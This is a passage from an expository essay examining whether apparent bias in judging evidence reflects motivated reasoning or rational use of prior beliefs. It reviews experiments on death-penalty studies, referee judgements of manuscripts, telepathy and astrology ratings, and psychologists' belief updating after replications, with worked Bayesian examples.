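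### Learning different things from the same evidence

Gershman reports that Jern and colleagues (2014) showed how rational people in the death penalty experiment could see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions, even though this looks like the clearest case of bias. If a supporter of the death penalty suspects researchers of distorting their findings, a study finding no deterrence may strengthen that suspicion, and with it her belief that executions deter crime.

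The argument requires a supporter of the death penalty to think researchers are more likely to be biased if executions deter crime than if they do not. Suppose that honest researchers report no deterrence with probability 0.2 if executions deter crime and 0.8 if they do not, while biased researchers always report none. A supporter starts out 80% sure of deterrence. She puts the probability that researchers are biased at 0.9 if deterrence is real, since they would have to be hiding it, and at 0.1 if it is not. For her, a report of no deterrence has probability 0.92 if deterrence is real and 0.82 if it is not, so the report raises her confidence slightly, to 82%. An opponent who starts at 20% and thinks all researchers are honest drops to 6%.

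If the supporter had thought bias equally likely whether or not deterrence is real, the report would have lowered her confidence. General distrust can weaken the effect of evidence but can't reverse it. A person can rationally become more confident after seeing contrary evidence only if she already believes something like "if I am right, the other side is corrupt". Some scientific schools may believe this about their rivals, but such a strong belief would need its own evidence. The models also explain an actual change in belief, which the original experiment did not measure.

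An experiment by Dorfman, Gershman and two colleagues supports a milder version of the idea, that beliefs about where outcomes come from affect how much people learn from them. Players chose between two mines, each of which gave gold with a fixed probability and otherwise gave rocks. In one condition a generous tycoon sometimes secretly replaced whatever was in the mine with gold. In another a bandit sometimes replaced it with rocks. When there was a tycoon, players could learn more about a mine from rocks than from gold, because only gold could have been planted. They did learn more from bad outcomes in that condition than in the one with the bandit, as the Bayesian account predicts. But overall they learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, so wishful thinking or general optimism may also have played a part.

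### When motives and priors can be told apart

In 2025 the political scientist Andrew Little published a formal proof that a wish to reach a conclusion can produce the same beliefs as a different prior. His paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, covers people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Each such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a possible person with different priors and no such wish who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence.

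Suppose that a researcher's wish multiplies her odds on a claim by four, whatever she has read. The evidence she has seen supports odds of 0.25, a probability of 20%, but she believes the claim at odds of 1, or 50%. She then reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence now supports odds of 0.75, or about 43%, but she believes the claim at odds of 3, or 75%. A colleague with no such wish who began at 50% and read the same study would also end at 75%. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the two will go on agreeing after every later study. Asking the researcher for her prior won't reveal the wish either, because she will say 50%.

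The result implies that people's responses to evidence cannot show that they are motivated if their priors are unknown, and that finding priors that would make those responses rational is not meaningful evidence that they are unmotivated. The second point applies to the models of Strevens and Jern as much as to any defence of a referee. Gershman accepts something close to this. He presents his examples as behaviour that a perfectly rational person could show, and says that whether humans are rational in this way is an unresolved empirical question. Some theorists no longer treat the two accounts as rivals. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, builds a computational model of motivated reasoning on Bayesian inference.

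The equivalence fails when an experimenter controls something that is normally hidden. If she supplies both the prior and the likelihood ratio, as in drawing balls from urns with known contents, Bayes' rule gives only one correct answer. People in such experiments typically use both numbers but combine them incorrectly, sometimes giving the prior too much weight and sometimes too little. If the experimenter supplies only the likelihood ratio, she can detect people who discount unwelcome messages, but not someone like the researcher above, whose wish raised her prior but who updates correctly on each study.

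A cleverer design removes surprise as a reason to distrust a source. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asks each participant to estimate some quantity, choosing a figure that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be reliable then tells her that the true figure is higher or lower. Since she considered both equally likely, she should trust the source equally whichever message she gets. The sceptic in the worked example doubted the study because it surprised her, but here the two messages are equally surprising. Little and Nunnari report that participants still tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted. A simple tendency to favour existing beliefs could not explain this, because neither message fitted those beliefs better than the other.

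Little and Nunnari test for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people learn things. A rational person's final belief does not depend on the order, but a wish that begins halfway through can affect only how someone judges what they learn afterwards. In their first experiment, participants judged real ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposition before they read reasons for or against it, and others learned afterwards. The order made no difference. Participants did rate reasons that fitted what they already thought as more persuasive, which is a standard sign of motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari did not count this as evidence of it, since people who sincerely trust their own judgement would do the same.

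In the second experiment, each participant had to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side from the start. Average beliefs had already begun to separate while participants were still reading, though Little and Nunnari had not planned the analysis that showed this.

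They suspect that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. Scientists also argue for a living, and the psychologist knows which side she is on before she opens the manuscript. But the participants were recruited online and judged propositions with no strong party label, so applying the results to referees is a guess. The two experiments suggest that critics are right about many everyday judgements but wrong about people who have a case to make.

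### Priors that were not reached fairly

Calling a judgement a reasonable use of prior knowledge assumes that the prior was itself reasonable, which Bayes' theorem does not guarantee. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* discusses people who went on believing that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged after courts had repeatedly thrown out lawsuits, and argues that they are better described as acting rationally from strongly skewed priors. The same defence does little for a scientist accused of bias, because it shows that her judgement is consistent with her prior but not that she was right to be so sure in the first place.

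A bias in forming the prior also makes later judgements look unbiased. The earlier reader's two small biases led her to 81% on evenly balanced evidence. If she then reads a negative study like the one in the worked example, she should give it a probability of about 0.61 of being sound. A reader who had stayed at 50%, as the evidence warranted, would give it 0.72. The first reader's calculation is correct, so an experimenter who recorded her prior and then tested her would find nothing wrong.

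Beliefs about which sources to trust can also be mistaken. Gershman mentions that the tobacco industry spent years undermining trust in studies of smoking, and that the fossil fuel industry did the same with climate science. Someone who absorbed that distrust and then discounted the evidence would be reasoning well from beliefs that an industry had spread for its own purposes.

Wishes may act directly on these supporting beliefs. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people whose wish for something to be true also affects their connected beliefs. People who do badly on a test, for example, are tempted to conclude that the test was inaccurate. In Strevens's calculation, the theory fell from 0.9 to 0.78 when the assumption had a probability of 0.6. If the psychologist decides after the failure that the assumption had a probability of only 0.3 all along, the theory falls only to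 0.86. Blaming the assumption is then motivated, even though the formula makes it look rational.

The psychologist can reply that a dozen successful experiments give her real knowledge, and she would be right if she also counted the ones that failed. Other researchers can check whether she did, but not what she hoped to find. Little and Nunnari trace the difficulty of telling bias from reasonable use of prior knowledge back at least to Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment on how scientists' prior beliefs affect their judgements of evidence.

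### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader with a fair prior can still make the mistake of counting it more than once. In the worked example, the sceptic gave the positive study a 0.44 probability of being sound only because she doubted the effect. If she then uses 0.44 as the study's soundness when working out how much its result should count, she counts her doubt a second time. Her belief in the effect rises to about 18% instead of 26%. After four positive studies treated this way, it would be 80% instead of 92%.

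She makes a further mistake if she treats the low rating as new evidence. She may tell colleagues that only poor studies find this effect, and become surer that it doesn't exist. But she rated the studies as poor because she thought the effect didn't exist, so the ratings can't support that opinion. In the worked example, a positive result can never lower anyone's belief in the effect.

Many people probably reason in a simpler way that gives a worse result. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes Bayesians, who consider several explanations and weight them by probability, from people who select one explanation and reason from that. The sceptic thinks the likelier explanation is that the study is unsound. If she adopts it and forgets the other, she learns nothing from the positive result and stays at 10%. She then treats the next positive study the same way, and even the twentieth.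 A slight preference can be enough to cause this, because it can decide which explanation she selects when the two are about equally likely.

A reader can avoid this by judging the study's soundness from its methods before she looks at the result, as participants do in experiments with blinded ratings. In the example, she rates its soundness at 0.7, and she should use only this figure when deciding how much the result counts.

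## Does wanting a result matter beyond expecting it?

Two researchers may be equally sure that a treatment works when only one of them has a reason to hope so. If motives distort how people weigh evidence, the hopeful researcher should judge a trial that finds no benefit more harshly. The two should judge it alike if most apparent bias is reasonable use of prior knowledge. Psychologists have tried several ways of making this comparison, mostly with students and paid online participants, but none fully rules out the explanation it was designed to exclude.

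### The death penalty experiment

The most frequently cited experiment cannot separate wanting a result from expecting it. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported that 48 undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, were more convinced by whichever of two invented studies supported their own view. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can drive the two sides further apart.

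Later researchers confirmed that people rate evidence in a biased way more easily than they confirmed that people's attitudes polarise. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They observed polarisation on capital punishment when they asked people to report how their attitudes had changed. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and then settled on a view. It concluded that the first kind of change, the only one that counts as polarisation, happens but not often.

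Both wishes and expectations could produce the lopsided ratings. A student who supports the death penalty usually also believes that it deters crime, so sorting students by what they support also sorts them by what they expect. Decades later, the psychologist Jared Celniker asked about the two separately in surveys, and the answers correlated at 0.72 to 0.76. Randomly assigning which result a student reads doesn't separate the wish from the expectation, because the student already has both.

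For this reason, Tappin and colleagues object to every experiment that changes only a study's result. In another common design, researchers attach a party's name to a policy and ask people whether they support the policy. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, notes that the same objection applies, since people who think their party is usually right can sensibly treat its endorsement as information. He and his colleagues had earlier pooled 51 experiments of these two types, but pooling experiments does not remove a flaw they share.

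The effects of wanting and expecting a result are also hard to separate when a problem has a correct answer. In two studies by McKenna and Dunning (2024), participants read numerical data on gun control and reached the correct conclusion more often when it agreed with their politics. But people who favour gun control also expect it to work, and readers who see the answer they expected have less reason to check their arithmetic.

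The political scientist Vittorio Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that experimenters can test whether wanting a result matters beyond expecting it only by manipulating the desire itself, and that earlier researchers had not cleanly done so.

### Rating a study before and after seeing its result

One alternative is to measure wishes and expectations separately, and to ask people what they think of a study's methods before they know its results. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four experiments that did this, with 4,010 people in total. Celniker's doctoral thesis describes them at length.

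In the capital punishment version, participants first marked on seven-point scales how far they supported the death penalty and how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They all then read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. Half of them rated the methods at this point, answering eight questions such as whether ten pairs was an appropriate sample. Only afterwards did they learn that the murder rate was lower in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. The other half learned this first and then rated the methods. Celniker ran this version twice, and the larger run, with 912 people in the analysis, gave these average ratings out of seven:

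| Earlier belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before seeing the result | Rated after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Above average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

Believers and doubters rated the methods equally before they knew the result. Afterwards their ratings differed by more than a point, nearly all of it because the doubters had lowered theirs. Celniker found the same pattern, though much weaker, with a study showing that trigger warnings do not reduce anxiety. In the remaining experiment, about 2,000 people read that either liberals or conservatives were more biased, and each group judged the finding against its own side more harshly.

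Celniker thinks this refutes the view that people only want to be accurate, because someone who wanted only the truth would not let a result change her opinion of the methods that produced it. Baron and Jost, two critics of his group's earlier work, had already rejected that premise. They think it is reasonable to ask whether a study's conclusions fit what one already believes.

The critics are right on this point, at least about overall quality. The two readers in the worked example had no preferred result, yet a positive result moved their ratings of the study in the same lopsided way, raising the believer's slightly and lowering the sceptic's sharply. So the gap between the two columns, and the fact that it comes mostly from doubters, can arise without anyone wanting a particular result.

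Celniker has a better case on narrower questions, such as whether ten pairs of states is a large enough sample, because the answer hardly depends on the result. His participants' eight answers were so closely correlated that he averaged them, so the doubters probably rated the sample lower along with everything else. That is harder to defend as good reasoning, but expectation could still explain it if people form a general impression of a study and let it influence every answer.

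The direct evidence on wishes comes from the two questions at the start of the survey, which measured how much people supported executions and how strongly they expected executions to deter crime. When Celniker put support and expectation into the same statistical model, each had its own effect on the ratings people gave after seeing the result. People with equally strong expectations still rated the study differently if their support for executions differed. Celniker and Ditto concluded from this that preferences and priors independently biased the ratings.

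Support and expectation each had only a small independent effect. Considered separately, each explained roughly 8 or 9% of the remaining variation in ratings. When the model included both, support explained about 1% and expectation about 2%, and the rest was overlap that the data could not assign to either. In the smaller capital punishment experiment, only expectation had a clear effect of its own, while in the trigger warning experiment, only support did.

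Part of the small apparent effect of support could also come from errors in measuring expectation. Suppose that wishes do nothing, and that the ratings depend only on how strongly people really expect executions to deter crime. Suppose also that answers to a single question about this correlate with the real expectation at 0.9. Support correlated with the answers at 0.76 in the larger experiment, so if the errors in the answers are unrelated to support, it must correlate with the real expectation at about 0.84. An analyst who predicted the ratings from both questions would then give expectation a weight of 0.61 and support a weight of 0.38, even though support had no influence. Such errors can inflate the weight given to support, but Celniker points out that they cannot produce the difference between early and late ratings, because random assignment makes them equal in both groups.

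The participants' final beliefs are also hard to explain if their motives were strong. People who rated the methods blind became more convinced that the death penalty deters crime, by 0.68 of a point on average, and those who rated them after seeing the result moved by about as much. Blind rating made a reliable difference, of a quarter of a point, only among the strongest doubters. Celniker was unsure why the lower ratings had so little effect. Perhaps many of the doubters reasoned well and, like the sceptic in the worked example, rated the study low but still gave its result its full weight.

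### A logic puzzle with an unwelcome rule

Other experimenters did what Merola asks for and gave people a reason to want a particular result. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan did this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Solvers must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people overlook the 7, and only about a fifth usually solve the puzzle, even when they are offered money.

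Dawson and colleagues suspected that people would find the card they usually overlook if they wanted the rule to be false. They gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, which sorted nearly all of them clearly into a high or a low group. The students then read about a study of monks and rabbis in which scientists wanted to test whether everyone of one emotional type had died early. Each card showed a person's emotional type on one side and an early or late death on the other. When the hypothesis concerned their own type, 46% of students chose the right two cards, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

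In a second experiment, the 80 participants supplied the stereotypes themselves, such as "all women are bad drivers". Of those testing an unflattering stereotype about their own group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of the other participants.

The difference is large, and students in the first experiment were randomly assigned to face a threatening rule or not. But people also do better at this puzzle when they merely suspect that the rule is false. Dawson and colleagues mention an experiment in which instructions to look for violations, together with hints that a drug company was disreputable, raised the success rate to about 35%. A healthy, emotionally steady student may simply doubt that all such people die young, and a woman who drives well knows an exception to the rule about women drivers.

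Dawson and colleagues offer a partial answer. Members of a group should also know exceptions to flattering claims about their group, yet they did no better than outsiders at testing those claims. Only 14 members tested them, and two of the 14 solved the puzzle, so the comparison is weak. The puzzle also shows only where people look for evidence, not whether someone who turned over the 7 and found a consonant would give that card its proper weight.

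The students responded to the threat in the right way in this case. Gilovich had earlier described people as asking "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one, and asking the stricter question is how to solve Wason's puzzle. A scientist who wants a rival's theory to be false may therefore think of a better test of it than the rival would.

### Loyalty to an assigned team

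Real partisans differ in what they know as well as in what they want. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial loyalties in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that randomly put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, some favourable to Spain (such as that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece) and others to Greece.

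The researchers separated two things that a simple count of right answers would mix up. One is how well a person can tell true statements from false ones, and the other is how readily she accepts statements of any kind. The usual formulas are

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true statements she accepts, F is the share of false ones she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a member of Team Spain accepts 70% of the true statements that favour Spain and 40% of the false ones. For statements that favour Greece, she accepts 60% and 30%. Her sensitivity is 0.78 for both countries, so she knows as much about one as the other. Her threshold is −0.14 for Spain and +0.14 for Greece, so she needs less evidence to accept something good about her own team.

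Hubeny and colleagues found that participants had a lower threshold for statements that suited their assigned team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

Signal detection theory, from which the formulas come, also explains why random assignment helps. An ideal judge accepts a statement when its likelihood ratio is greater than

(prior odds that it is false) × (cost of accepting a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth)

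Two groups may require different amounts of evidence for a result because they have different expectations about it or because they weigh the possible errors differently. Wanting a result changes how they weigh the errors. Democrats and Republicans may differ in both ways. Randomly assigned teams should have the same expectations on average, so a difference in the evidence they require should come from how they weigh the errors.

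This is the cleanest evidence in the section that wanting something to be true matters by itself, but the test might have changed expectations as well. Someone who thinks well of herself and learns that she has a Spanish sort of character may conclude that the Spanish are clever, and so expect them to have won many Nobel Prizes. Survey respondents also lose nothing by calling a pleasant statement true, so some of the shift may be motivated responding, in which people give answers they do not believe.

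Answering Nobel Prize trivia is also very different from refereeing a paper. The participants mostly had to guess, and a small preference can sway a guess, whereas a referee has detailed methods to assess. But if the threshold moves for a made-up team such as Team Spain, it might move further for a theory on which a researcher has spent a career.

### Accepting weak evidence for a welcome claim

Prior knowledge can justify judging unwelcome studies harshly, but it gives much less reason to be lenient with bad evidence that supports one's own side.

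Jettinghoff's *Believe What You Will* (2025) found in four studies that people were willing to treat poor information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favoured what they preferred to believe. Similarly, in Ditto and colleagues' sham enzyme experiment, people who received good news rated a test with a 10% false positive rate as highly valid.

Expectations can account for a little of this. An anecdote might have only a 0.2 chance of being reliable. With the other figures from the worked example, a reader who is 90% sure of the claim should raise that chance to 0.27 when the anecdote supports it, because a reliable source would probably have reported the same thing. That increase is too small to justify treating the anecdote as evidence.

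Still, people mostly prefer to believe what they already believe, so the four studies don't fully separate wanting a result from expecting it. Jettinghoff's last two experiments separate the two better, because they gave participants a moral motive for reaching a conclusion. With that motive, even people who said that beliefs should rest on unbiased evidence counted anecdotes selectively.

Celniker's data fit less well with this. The believers he tested raised their rating of the welcome study only from 5.19 to 5.32, which could have been chance. Perhaps people upgrade a welcome anecdote because they would otherwise have no evidence for their view, but see no need to upgrade a study that already looks respectable.

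Jettinghoff also asked people whether goals other than accuracy should influence what they believe. Many approved of social, emotional and especially moral goals. Only those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias. Kunda and most of her successors assume that motivated reasoners have to hide their motives from themselves, but people who see nothing wrong with their motives would not need to hide them. Scientists presumably disapprove of such influences more than most people do, but the experiments with moral motives suggest that disapproval does not fully protect against bias.

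### Good news and bad news

The experiments described so far concern how people look for evidence and judge it. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues claim to have found a bias in how people then change their beliefs. They ask people to estimate their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or burglary, tell them the average rate for people like them, and ask for a new estimate. People tend to revise their estimates more when the average is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher. Sharot and Neil Garrett conclude that people learn more from good news than from bad.

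Punit Shah, Adam Harris and several colleagues replied that people with no preference about the outcome would produce the same pattern in this task. For example, a non-smoker might know that 30% of people get some disease and reasonably put her own risk at 10%. When the experimenter tells her that the average is 30%, she rightly keeps her estimate because she already knew this, but the analysis counts her as having ignored bad news.

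Even people who learn from both good and bad news should not change their estimates of their own risk by equal amounts. Suppose a woman's healthy habits halve her odds of an illness compared with the average person's. If she thought the average risk was 40% and learns that it is 30%, her estimate of her own risk should fall from 25% to about 17.6%, a drop of 7.4 percentage points. If she had thought the average was 20%, her estimate should rise from 11.1% to 17.6%, a rise of 6.5 points. She was wrong about the average by ten points in both cases, but her estimate changes more after the good news, without any optimism on her part.

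Garrett and Sharot answered with new tests, some of which classified news as good or bad by comparing it with people's estimates of the average risk, and reported that the bias survived. In 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Ulrike Hahn ran the task with neutral life events, which people have little reason to hope for or fear, and found lopsided updating there too. If the method produces apparent optimism even about neutral events, its results can't be trusted as evidence of optimism about cancer. To support their claim, Sharot and Garrett would have to show that the imbalance is reliably larger when people care about the outcome.

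Sommer and colleagues argue that people cannot choose what to believe, so a wish can affect only the earlier steps of finding and judging evidence.

Several findings agree with this. The threatened students in the puzzle experiment looked for evidence in a different place. Celniker's doubters marked down the study's methods far more than they resisted its conclusion. Little and Nunnari found suggestive evidence that people who knew which side they would have to argue paid selective attention to what they read, which would explain why knowing their side early affected their beliefs more. But because a wish can be equivalent to a different prior, as Little proved, experiments that don't control the prior cannot confirm that wishes have no effect on the final step.

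## Do researchers judge studies in their own field by the result?

Some experimenters have tested scientists instead of students and paid volunteers. They usually write versions of a paper with the same methods but different results, then ask each specialist to review one version. The specialists mostly judged the methods by the result. But researchers who tracked scientists' beliefs before and after real replications saw little sign that the scientists attacked studies that contradicted their beliefs.

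### Referees and the direction of a result

In the 1970s, behaviourist psychologists, who used rewards to change how people act, disagreed with their critics about whether rewards backfire. The critics thought that a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles will lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, used this dispute to test whether a study's result affects how referees judge it. He sent a manuscript about an invented experiment on rewards to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and 67 returned a review.

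All the referees read the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney randomly assigned them to five versions of the rest. In one, the children who had received prizes did better than the others after the prizes stopped. In another he swapped the labels, so that these children did worse. A third version had no results. The last two had ambiguous data, followed by a discussion claiming either that the prizes had done no harm or that they had. The referees gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

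| | Prizes did no harm | Prizes did harm | No results | Ambiguous, read as no harm | Ambiguous, read as harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation to the editor | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Referees who noticed a mistake | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

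The referees rated the same methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported behaviourism than when they contradicted it. They usually advised the editor to accept the supportive version with moderate revisions, and to reject the contradictory one or ask for major revisions. They scored the paper's scientific contribution about the same with supportive results as with no results, but about two points lower with contradictory ones. Celniker's doubters showed much the same pattern.

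The last row of the table concerns an error that Mahoney had overlooked in his own manuscript, which described dividing eight children into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 referees with the welcome version pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 with the unwelcome one. This difference is harder to defend than a low rating, because a reader may sensibly doubt a study whose result surprises her, but the arithmetic was equally wrong in both versions. The referees with the welcome version seem to have read less carefully, as Ditto would predict.

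Still, groups of 12 and 14 are very small. The referees with ambiguous data noticed the error more often when the discussion supported their presumed view, the reverse of what bias should produce. Mahoney inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they reviewed for and never asked them directly. The referees also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, they scored 0.03 on the quality of the methods, though they had predicted 0.69. When referees disagree this much, a difference between two small groups could easily be much larger or smaller than the true effect.

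EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest for science editors, describes a larger study of the same kind. Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two medical journals assess a report of a clinical trial in which the treatment either worked or made no difference. The reviewers gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, found fewer errors in it and recommended it for publication more often. They had no obvious theory to protect, so a general liking for positive findings may have been enough to bias their judgement.

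The subject of a paper can also affect how scientists see its methods. *Scientists' Evaluations of Research* describes an experiment in which medical faculty and research psychologists read short accounts of flawed studies. They overlooked the flaws more often, and were more willing to see the study published, when it concerned something important, such as heart disease rather than heartburn. Their general impression of the study may have swayed them, as it may have swayed Celniker's participants. In Mahoney's data, referees' ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with their final recommendations.

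A study's results probably influence referees less than the best-known experiments suggest. According to a Discover magazine article about a later, preregistered field experiment, earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects.

### Telepathy and astrology

Jonathan Koehler's two 1993 experiments were better suited to separating wishes from expectations, though he did not find that wishes were needed to bias ratings. MacCoun (1998) describes both in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*. In the first, Koehler led 297 science graduate students to hold weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues, then showed them good or poor studies of those issues. The students preferred the studies that agreed with their new beliefs, especially when the beliefs were strong. They are unlikely to have cared how the invented issues turned out, so an expectation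 seems to be enough to bias ratings.

Koehler's second experiment tested people who did care. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or about 74 and 39 people. Each read about an invented telepathy experiment that had either worked or failed. In the good versions, the experimenters had kept the sender and receiver apart, chosen the targets at random, and used judges who didn't know the right answers. Both groups rated the study higher when its result supported their view.

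MacCoun found it intriguing that the effect was stronger among the sceptics. The difference was only marginally significant, and it could have a cause other than stronger prejudice. In the earlier worked example, a study had a 0.7 chance of being sound before anyone saw its result. A sceptic who is certain that telepathy does not exist should lower that chance to 0.32 after a positive result and raise it to 0.81 after a negative one. A parapsychologist who is 90% sure that telepathy does exist should move to 0.77 and 0.56. The gap between the two ratings is more than twice as large for the sceptic, even though neither reader prefers one result to the other.

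Koehler thought some of the effect might be a legitimate use of prior beliefs, provided that scientists judge the strength of the evidence soundly. In support of this, prior beliefs affected overall judgements of a study more than answers to specific, analytical questions. A study's credibility depends partly on what it found, but the finding has no bearing on details such as whether the sender and receiver were in separate rooms.

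MacCoun was not fully persuaded, because much of the research suggests that people misjudge the strength of the evidence itself. He thought it less controversial to argue, as in signal detection theory, that two scientists may need different amounts of evidence because they fear different mistakes. A sceptic who thinks that endorsing a false claim of telepathy would be nine times worse than missing a real one should accept the claim only if it is at least 90% likely to be true. A colleague who thinks the two errors equally bad should accept anything above 50%. If both put the probability at 70%, the sceptic will reject the claim and the colleague will accept it, and neither is biased. MacCoun points out, though, that this justifies different verdicts but not different judgements of how strong the evidence is. Koehler also found that scientists endorse the usual norms of their profession,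 which include judging work by impersonal criteria, so the respondents were probably not following a principle they would have stated openly.

Hergovich and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment on a topic where nearly all the participants expected the same result. They asked 711 psychologists to rate a short abstract of a study in which researchers tried to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or willingness to share money. In some versions the predictions were based on personality traits, and in others on astrological factors such as sun signs. The predictions either worked or failed, and the study's methods were of low, medium or high quality, with samples of 27 to 187 people. The psychologists rated the astrology research as better when the predictions failed.

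In the failed versions, the main astrological factors predicted only 2 of the 40 behaviours, which is what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. In the successful versions they predicted 15. A good referee would suspect a mistake on reading that the stars had predicted how many parties 27 students attended. Abstracts also contain few details of the methods, so readers have little to judge except the result. The experiment therefore confirms that psychologists judge studies by what they expect, but it is weak evidence about motives, since few psychologists have a strong personal stake in astrology being false.

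### Changing one's mind after a replication

A scientist can mark down a study and still give its result the right weight, as the sceptic in the worked example did, so ratings do not show whether researchers change their minds. For a doctoral thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) measured the beliefs of 1,096 psychologists before and after large teams of laboratories had repeated some well-known experiments.

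Each psychologist read summaries of up to three findings in social psychology whose replications were not yet public. In one of the original studies, 180 people looked at a map of an imaginary city. Americans placed a rich resident further north than a poor one, and people in Hong Kong did the opposite. The psychologists estimated the true size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation). Twelve to eighteen months later they read the replication results and made both estimates again.

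McDiarmid then calculated what each psychologist should have believed. He treated a psychologist's opinion as a bell curve centred on her estimate, with its width set by how sure she was that the effect was more than trivial, and the replication as a second bell curve. The model averages the two and gives more weight to the narrower one, the same rule Druckman and McGrath applied to trust in a source.

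McDiarmid gives an example of a psychologist who estimates an effect at 0.25 and is 85% sure that it is more than trivial, meaning above 0.1. The psychologist's prior distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.145. A replication then estimates the effect at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Because the replication is more precise than her prior, it should get about 89% of the weight when she combines the two. Her new estimate should be 0.07, and she should be only 27% sure that the effect is more than trivial.

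The psychologists moved in the right direction, but not as far as the model did:

| | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | What the model advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The researchers moved about 60% of the way down to the model's figure when the evidence counted against an effect, and about 40% of the way up when it supported one. Going by these averages, they treated a disappointing replication as if it were about 4 times more likely if the effect was trivial than if it was not, compared with about 31 times in the model.

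The model may account for part of this gap because it assumes that readers fully trust the replication as a test of the original finding. Many psychologists think that replications fail because of some unnoticed difference in the setting or the participants. But an average of 28% would be justified only if they saw roughly a 40% chance that the replication revealed nothing about the effect. Even among people who gave the replication top marks for quality and for similarity to the original, confidence fell to 17%, compared with 4% in the model. McDiarmid calculated that the psychologists' updates would be right only if their initial opinions had been nearly three times firmer than they had stated.

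McDiarmid expected motivated reasoning to explain the shortfall and tested for it in several ways. Some of the psychologists rated the replication's methods before learning its result. Those who had believed most strongly in an effect did not become clearly more critical of the replication after its disappointing result. One analysis found a slight tendency to do so, but two others did not. They also did not find more differences between the replication and the original. The psychologists had also predicted how much they would change their beliefs in response to various results, and they changed them slightly more than predicted after learning the real one.

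He also asked how much each person wanted a finding to hold up. Those who wanted this more lowered their confidence more when a replication went badly, but only because they had started out more confident. Among people who started equally confident, those who strongly wanted the finding to hold up ended about four percentage points more confident than those with no preference. That could be a small effect of wishful thinking, though it was barely statistically significant. In their journal article, McDiarmid and his colleagues reported no evidence that personal investment discouraged people from updating their beliefs.

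UC Merced, where one of McDiarmid's co-authors works, took the study as grounds for hope that motivated reasoning affects behavioural scientists less than some people fear (UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021)). That seems fair for findings like the one about the map, but hardly any participants can have built a career on where people in Hong Kong expect the rich to live. MacCoun reports that researchers reliably produced biased ratings among people with extreme attitudes but had trouble doing so among moderates, and Mahoney and Koehler each recruited people from committed camps. McDiarmid's participants may also have guessed that he was studying whether they would change their minds, and tried to look open-minded. Another 482 psychologists did not accept the invitation to the second round, and the most stubborn may have been among them.

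The shortfall was proportionally larger when replications succeeded than when they failed. This also fits poorly with an explanation based on motives, because people protecting findings they liked should have resisted failed replications most.

### Reading several results together

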